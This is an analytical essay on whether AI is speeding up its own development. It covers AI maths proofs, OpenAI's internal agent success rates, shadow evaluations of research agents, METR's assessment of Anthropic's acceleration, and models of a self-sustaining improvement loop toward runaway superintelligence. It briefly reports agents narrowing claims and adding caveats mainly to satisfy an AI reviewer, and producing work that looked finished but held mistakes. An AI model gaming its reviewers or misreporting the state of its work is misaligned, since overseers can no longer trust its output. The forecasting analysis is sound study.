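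These forecasts support extrapolation where there is a test score to extend, but no such score existed for original proofs in 2025. The date of a breakthrough also depends on when someone tries. After OpenAI announced its August results, people used two models already on the market to prove one of them, that non-sofic groups exist. Knowing the answer made this easier, but the models may have had the ability for some time before anyone used it.

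### Which parts of AI research are as easy to check

Mowshowitz quotes the writer Nabeel Qureshi as saying that anyone who still doubts AI's prospects now needs a strong reason to think other knowledge work is harder than mathematics. One reason to think so for some AI research is that its results are more expensive to check than mathematical ones, and the checks are less certain.

Some programming work is almost as easy to check as a proof. If an AI system rewrites a program to run faster on the same chip, a researcher can time both versions and compare their outputs. Many bug fixes and improvements to well-defined algorithms are similarly easy to check. Companies can run thousands of attempts, keep the successes and use them to train the next model. Progress in mathematics is most likely to carry over to these tasks.

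Improving the training of a large model is harder because experiments can mislead. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to a training method, of which ten help. If an experiment detects 90% of the helpful changes but also wrongly approves 5% of the useless ones, it will approve nine real improvements and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the approved changes will help. Repeating the experiments would remove most of the errors but take more compute. In mathematics, Lean would reject any false proof of a fixed and correct formal statement.

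A change that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and a company can afford few full-scale tests. Researchers also have no agreed way to judge the answers in other parts of the work, such as deciding whether a new safety test measures the right thing. Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI will soon write and optimise code extremely well, but much weaker evidence that it will soon be able to run a whole research programme.

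### Solving problems and choosing them

In nearly all the cases above, people had posed the problem long before an AI system solved it. The results are therefore mainly evidence about superhuman mathematics in the narrow sense of proving theorems that others have stated.

Some specialists see the results mainly as skilled recombination. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio says he was stunned by the August result on non-sofic groups until he studied it closely. Its key step combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, praised the proof as "creative and at the same time elementary". Stephen Miller said the sphere-packing result depended on an argument from his own 2016 paper and accused OpenAI of research misconduct. OpenAI said it was meeting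 the standards expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper.

Others put more weight on how hard people had tried before. Bloom had criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI, because many of the ones AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. But he considers the solutions to the unit-distance problem and two others a watershed, since these were famous questions with a long record of partial results. He and Adamczewski point out that even famously difficult problems are sometimes solved by a small change that everyone had missed. It can take experts a long time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

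One way to judge that is by what other mathematicians do with a proof. Within months, several groups had built on the unit-distance result, and one of them reported that a well-known conjecture about sums and products is false for the real numbers. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis introduced a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers meet given conditions, and four other papers in the same release cite it. This looks like an early form of theory building, although the paper presents its main contribution as making two existing methods work together.

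Mathematicians can't build on work they don't understand. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, though Lean later verified their result. At a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October, many mathematicians complained that AI companies were publishing papers almost no one could follow. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

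## Whether test results carry over to real research work

Most of the evidence for fast progress comes from tasks that a program can check, such as formal proofs and METR's software tasks. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good. AI research involves a lot of this kind of work. If AI systems are much worse at it, or improve at it more slowly, extrapolating from benchmarks will give too early a date for an AI system that can do research. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin lists the nature of this gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

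In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a reason to expect only a small gap between test results and real research work. He argued that much of a researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, which are now within the time horizon of leading models. Two AI companies have since published figures on how well their agents do such tasks.

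### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam used those figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do. He estimated that agents' success rate drops below 80% on real internal tasks longer than about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting capability-index scores into METR-style horizons gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either projection implied, so he thinks the gap is widening.

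The 16 minutes already include an upward adjustment, because some requests were ambiguous or impossible and the agents' tools sometimes failed. These problems matter a lot when the required success rate is high. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Given how quickly OpenAI's success rate falls with task length, that would cut the 80% horizon to just over a third of its length.

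Part of the gap arises because METR and OpenAI determine human task times differently. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), explains that its testers have no context for the particular task. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, know their own code. Naam reports that this difference could make METR's times as much as ten times longer, but replies that the gaps he finds are larger than that. They are, but correcting for a factor of ten would leave a gap of only three- to fourfold, or about eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The right correction is uncertain because OpenAI estimates human times instead of measuring them.

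### What counts as success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers January to July. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Excluding those cases probably favours tasks that are easy to check, so success on open-ended work may be lower than the reported figures.

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), extends the data to October and gives success rates for several kinds of work. The table also includes figures from two news accounts of the report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories may overlap.

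| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

Clark's argument holds for only some of these tasks. Launching experiments was one of his examples, yet agents succeeded at only about a third of training-run launches. Their success rates were lowest in engineering, even though AI scores well on engineering benchmarks. A likely reason is that a company's own systems are large, interconnected and undocumented in places, while a benchmark task comes with everything needed to solve it.

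These rates count only tasks that agents completed without help. An agent that finishes a six-hour job after one correction presumably counts as a failure, although it may have saved the researcher most of a day. Over half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, but the figure doesn't show how much each one contributed. An intervention could have been a reminder about a file name or the idea that made the work succeed.

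Researchers evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 surveyed researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. In October, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day. But according to TechRadar, work that appeared finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

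Task selection also makes the trend hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If they learn which tasks agents do badly and stop delegating them, the success rate rises even if the models stay the same. If growing confidence leads them to delegate harder tasks, the rate understates progress. OpenAI saw signs of the second effect, since researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

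Google's figures cover only one period, so they don't show a growth rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research end to end, and that some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved. This is compatible with Naam's view of present abilities.

### Whether the gap is growing

AI could be much worse at real work than at benchmark tasks and still improve equally fast at both. On a logarithmic chart, the real-work line would run parallel to METR's but lower. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so with a four-month doubling time, AI would reach milestones in real work about 20 months later than the same milestones on benchmarks. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, the delay gets longer every year.

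METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning how closely they resembled the untidy conditions of real work. According to emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, messiness hurt AI systems more than people, but the systems improved about as fast on messy tasks as on neat ones. This is early evidence that AI systems are improving about as fast at real work as on tests. However, the comparison dates from early 2025, and even METR's messier tasks needed a result that a program could score.

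OpenAI's November data allow a rough check on more recent models. The first two rows of the table below are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting METR's logistic curve to those figures, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their time ranges).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
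| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's recent trend. The improvement is visible even without a fitted curve, since agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than in March on tasks half as long.

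The 80% horizon hardly grew, which agrees with Naam, but this result is fragile because it depends on extending the curve well beyond the two groups of tasks. If success on the longer tasks had differed by one percentage point in each month, at 14% in March and 34% in October, the 80% horizon would have grown 2.3-fold instead of 1.3-fold. Naam's estimate should be more reliable because he worked from OpenAI's charts, which contain more groups. But it covers only the four months from June to October, in which METR's trend would predict about one doubling. On the October curve, a doubling would raise success on a task near the 80% mark by only about eight percentage points, from 72% to 80%. A modest change in which tasks researchers delegated could hide an improvement of that size.

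The forecast depends heavily on which growth rate is right. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach a 40-hour week in March 2029 if it doubled every four months, and around the end of 2030 if it doubled every seven. At the 19-month doubling time implied by the last row of the table, it would take until 2038. Naam has good evidence that present abilities on real work are far below the benchmark figures, but his claim that they are also growing much more slowly needs data from a longer period to support it.

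### Agents with a whole research question

Success rates on single tasks leave out much of what a researcher does, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question and when to start again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills with what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of an unpublished research paper, then ask the original authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because the original paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

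The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about finding a way to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for AI chips, and full web access.

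The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and later asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, so even people who study AI agents had underestimated how well they would handle the engineering.

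The original authors still clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a new contribution and the writing. One agent had tested a few possible warning signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

Both agents started well, proposing hypotheses that the original researchers recognised as similar to their own early ideas. They did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on weak evidence, and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining 110 hours. Each agent also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing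 their claims. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money did not hold them back.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. They had five runs in total, two of them pilots, on two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the humans, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

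The study is good evidence that the agents tested in mid-2026 could not manage a research project alone. It didn't measure how fast agents are improving, and companies have since released stronger models. The team also says it doesn't know how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from improving measurable things, such as training speed or a test score, agents could greatly speed it up without being able to write a good paper.

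### What is known about research taste

Research taste, or knowing which experiments to run, is the ability people most often say AI lacks. Suppose a company has 100 ideas, ten of which would work, and enough computing power to test only ten. If it chose ideas at random, it would find one that works on average. A researcher whose choices were four times as likely to succeed would find four.

Most of the evidence about AI's research taste is opinion. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's researchers think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They have an interest in believing this, but they also see AI agents' work every day.

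OpenAI also asked staff where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. These accounts suggest that AI is starting to contribute ideas, but they come from a few people and don't show how much the ideas improved the models.

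Research taste is hard to measure, partly because nobody learns what the rejected experiments would have found. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on the P-Zero Research test, but that test covered only tasks with verifiable outcomes. METR's request for new evaluations was closer to real research, and it produced nothing useful. The two results are compatible, because predicting which of several proposals will raise a score is easier than deciding what is worth measuring.

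The shadow evaluations also suggest that taste combines several skills. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses but were poor at deciding when a negative result was convincing and what to try next. The AI reviewers could identify many weaknesses that the agents failed to fix. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI judge of research could drive rapid progress, because developers could use its verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. They could not tell whether their AI reviewers were reliable enough, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdict.

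### Programmers' speed and finished software

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a reason to be cautious about any survey in which staff estimate their own speed-up, including those at Anthropic.

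The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer tools made developers faster. However, METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up.

Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose a developer needs two hours to do a task by hand, while an agent needs three. Four agents working in parallel would finish four tasks in three hours instead of the eight they would take by hand, which is more than twice as fast even though each task takes 50% longer.

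AI speeds up coding more than it increases the output of finished software. METR reported in March 2026 that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's automated tests would not be fit to merge into the project. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

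One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of producing a release. If it had been 36% of the work, and everything else took as long as before, a 180% increase in coding speed (2.8 times as fast) would raise total output by 30%. Even if writing code took no time, output would be only about 56% higher than at the start, unless AI also sped up testing, reviewing and deciding what to build.

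## Whether AI speeds up its own development

A company whose programmers work several times faster may not improve its AI models faster, because research also needs computing power, time for training runs and good judgement about what to try. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that AI's help is already overcoming these limits. Their main support is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

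### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models.

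The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. According to the third-party notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed. For the period since October 2025, METR got a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate.

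Anthropic estimated a ratio of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (a system card is the technical and safety document that comes with a model). METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training these three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could still argue that Anthropic had made one jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace.

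The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The ratio also depends on the scale of the index. Stretching only the top of the scale would make recent progress look faster, although stretching the whole scale would leave the ratio unchanged. The right spacing of the top scores depends on how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, which METR had to assume. Under other assumptions the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

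When METR repeated the analysis with models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. At a ratio of 1.4, a year of work would produce about 17 months of progress at the old rate, instead of nearly two years.

| Estimate | Recent pace, compared with the earlier one |
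|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card (September) | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not be surprising) |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It also draws on interviews and on internal data that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed with the judgement. A milestone two years away at the old pace would arrive in about 18 months at the low end of the 1.3 to 3 range, and in eight months at the high end.

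METR lists reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, so the pace may not have doubled for open-ended work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. For example, if its normal rate was a third higher than the measured one, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.4. But METR may instead have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

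### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from scaling training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share would mean that AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast if the causes add, or 1.7 times if they multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The AI Futures Project used the lower figure in its November forecasts.

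AI was mostly assisting people at Anthropic, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. Staff disagreed about how much of the company's speed-up came from AI. Brinsa cites one researcher who recalled that people had skipped some experiments because coding up an idea could take a day or two. With AI's help, they now tried many more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

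*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests instead that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. The public index shows that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

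This is a serious alternative, and it is partly compatible with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. A second speed-up at either company would be better evidence that AI is responsible. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, but outsiders can't see enough of the data to judge how strong those signs are.

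Another critic, Naam, accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but attributes much of the publicly visible change to its catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. METR ruled out a faster build-up of training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

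LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fit the data quite well. The jump would be a one-off gain that forecasters should not extrapolate. But the 1.63 ratio is still within METR's confidence interval, so this reading makes the estimated acceleration smaller without removing it.

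### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's conclusions depended on it. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as quoted by Brinsa. The missing material includes its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, so the 80% figure is harder to check than the AECI ratio.

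Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how it stood against its safety policy.

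That policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

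Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its internal ones. In its public risk report in August, it acknowledged that AI had sped up development significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

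The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered for the policy, though it has no scientific importance. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

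If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates how much more by working backwards from the doubled pace.

The first step splits the growth of effective compute into its hardware and software parts. Let c be the share of past progress that came from training compute. If that part keeps growing as before, the software part has to improve s times as fast to double the total:

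c + (1 − c) × s = 2, so s = (2 − c)/(1 − c)

The value of s is 2.5 if compute supplies a third of progress and 3 if it supplies half. Cotra gives the same range for a full doubling of the pace, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the pace may not have quite doubled and AI may not explain all of the increase.

The next step separates the researchers' work from the computing power they need for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in economics in which output depends on inputs multiplied together. With labour L and experiment compute K equally important, the rate of software progress is proportional to

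L^½ × K^½

AI speeds up the labour but doesn't supply extra chips. To make software progress s times as fast with the usual amount of experiment compute, labour (L) has to rise by a factor of s². Making progress two to three times as fast therefore requires labour to be four to nine times as productive.

The table applies both formulas to other values of the overall speed-up. The lower number in each range is the result if compute supplies a third of progress, and the higher number is the result if it supplies half.

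| Overall progress | Software progress | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The labour figures vary far more than the overall speed-up, because the formula squares any error in s. If METR's 1.3 is right, researchers need only be a little over twice as productive. METR's upper figure of 3 would require about ten times that productivity.

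Cotra adds a further correction because ideas get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a company needs a growing amount of labour just to hold the new pace. Suppose that at the old pace the combined research input had to double every two years, and that hiring and new chips supplied this growth. At 2.5 times the pace, the input must grow by 1.25 doublings a year instead of 0.5. Hiring and new chips still supply 0.5, so AI has to supply the other 0.75. Since labour counts for only half of the input, AI's boost to labour must double 1.5 times a year. A boost that started at 6.25 would have to reach about 10.5 after six months just to hold the 2.5-times pace. If the input had to double every year at the old pace, the boost would have to reach about 18.

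Cotra's own estimate is about 10, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible. A tenfold boost means each researcher does ten days' worth of thinking, reading and coding in a day. This is worth more than having ten times as many staff, because a team of ten loses time to coordination. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### What staff say about their own speed

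Cotra notes that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated how much the most capable internal model increased their productivity. The average answer in October was about 12 times. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

The similarity of the two estimates, 10 and 12, is little reason to be more confident in either. Modest changes to Cotra's assumptions give anything from about 4 to nearly 20. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering them. An employee who works 12 times faster on some tasks may spend the rest of the week waiting for training runs. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial also thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

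In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown this.

Code output gives a less subjective estimate. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Assuming the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) found that in every model he tried, coding agents at least doubled a researcher's output. For example, if coding has a weight of 40% in a Cobb–Douglas model and other inputs stay the same, eight times as much code raises output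 by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the one about verbosity is especially doubtful because AI can easily produce long code. His result is also only a minimum. A boost of 2.3 would be enough to make overall progress 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, but far too little to double it. The figures on code therefore support a real speed-up without showing that it is as large as Cotra thinks.

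### When the loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting a runaway process. A runaway process requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough that the next improvement comes at least as quickly, even though it is harder to find.

Economists describe this feedback with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency also doubles the work they can do, because the same chips can run twice as many copies. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much research as the last, but there is also twice as much AI labour to do it, so each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes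 longer.

The need for experiment compute raises this threshold. In Cotra's model, doubling labour with the same number of chips multiplies research by only √2 (about 1.4). r would then have to be at least 2 for the loop to keep its speed. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − w) times as long as the one before, where w is the weight of labour in research (1 if only labour matters, ½ if experiment compute matters equally). The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes six months and the number of chips stays fixed.

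| Returns to research effort (r) | Fourth doubling, if only labour matters | Fourth doubling, if experiment compute matters equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 months | 41 months |
| 1.5 | 3 months | 8.5 months |
| 2.5 | 1.7 months | 4.9 months |

With r at 1.5, the loop accelerates in one case and slows in the other, even though research returns are the same. So two people could agree on how quickly AI is getting better at research and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and still disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating.

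Real companies fall between these cases. They keep buying chips, so progress continues even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Better algorithms can also make experiments need less compute, so the same hardware can run more of them. But testing whether a method works in a very large model may still take a great deal of compute. Until AI can do all the research, the work that only people can do also limits progress.

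METR found no significant limits from algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It also found no strongly diminishing returns, and concluded that there was a significant risk of further acceleration. This is the most direct evidence that AI may strongly speed up its own development, but METR is not confident in it. METR's understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

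Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect compounding gains by default, and that naively extrapolating them would lead to superintelligence within a year. Gains compound only if AI's help grows faster than the problems get harder. A doubled pace in one year could reflect compounding gains or a feedback loop that raises the pace once and then levels off.

### The case that the loop is too weak

In September, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he thinks diminishing returns would still slow its progress and that runaway improvement would need a major conceptual breakthrough.

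One way to picture a weak loop, which may differ from Naam's own calculation, is to ask how much further progress each gain in AI produces through faster research. If every gain leads to a further gain a fifth as large, the total is

1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25

If the fraction is a fifth, the loop adds 25% to progress and then fades; if it is a tenth, the loop adds about 11%. The loop sustains itself only if the fraction reaches 1.

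In this picture, METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a much stronger loop than Naam's. Progress 1.7 times as fast would require a fraction of about 0.41, and the loop would then need to be only about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself. A doubled pace would therefore be a good reason to revise Naam's estimate, but he could still be right about a runaway process, because a loop can speed up research a great deal while staying well below the threshold.

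Naam based his case largely on OpenAI's internal data. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An AI that ran a research programme alone would have to complete a long series of much harder tasks, so Naam considers help with small tasks a poor guide to full automation. If an agent never recovered from a failure, it would complete 20 of the short tasks in a row only about 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as LeCun's argument about accumulating mistakes. Real agents often do recover.

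Tom Cunningham and colleagues similarly judged in September that the loop was "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. Their judgement and Naam's estimate both predate METR's report. Naam discussed that report in November and remained sceptical, for the reasons about catching up and spending described above. He also called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible, given that Anthropic says AI may soon double the company's pace of progress.

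### The companies' own measures

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research Claude does at each of several levels of independence. The most quoted figure is the share of work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks, while the company recorded none that AI completed fully autonomously.

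The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's tasks take time and someone has to supervise them.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the index's rapid rise to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and plausibly to near full automation by the end of that year. The record is so short that the result depends heavily on the method of extrapolation. If February's share is taken as 1%, a straight line through the February and August shares reaches 100% in early 2028, while a straight line in log-odds reaches 92% in February 2027. Neither line shows when AI will be able to do the remaining work without supervision.

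Anthropic made the ratings with its own models, which it sells, and it planned to list on the stock market in November. A high score could attract investors, but evidence of rapid self-improvement could also bring new safety obligations and calls for regulation. The direction of any bias is therefore hard to predict. The August risk report, at least, made the speed-up seem smaller to the public than the internal evidence supported.

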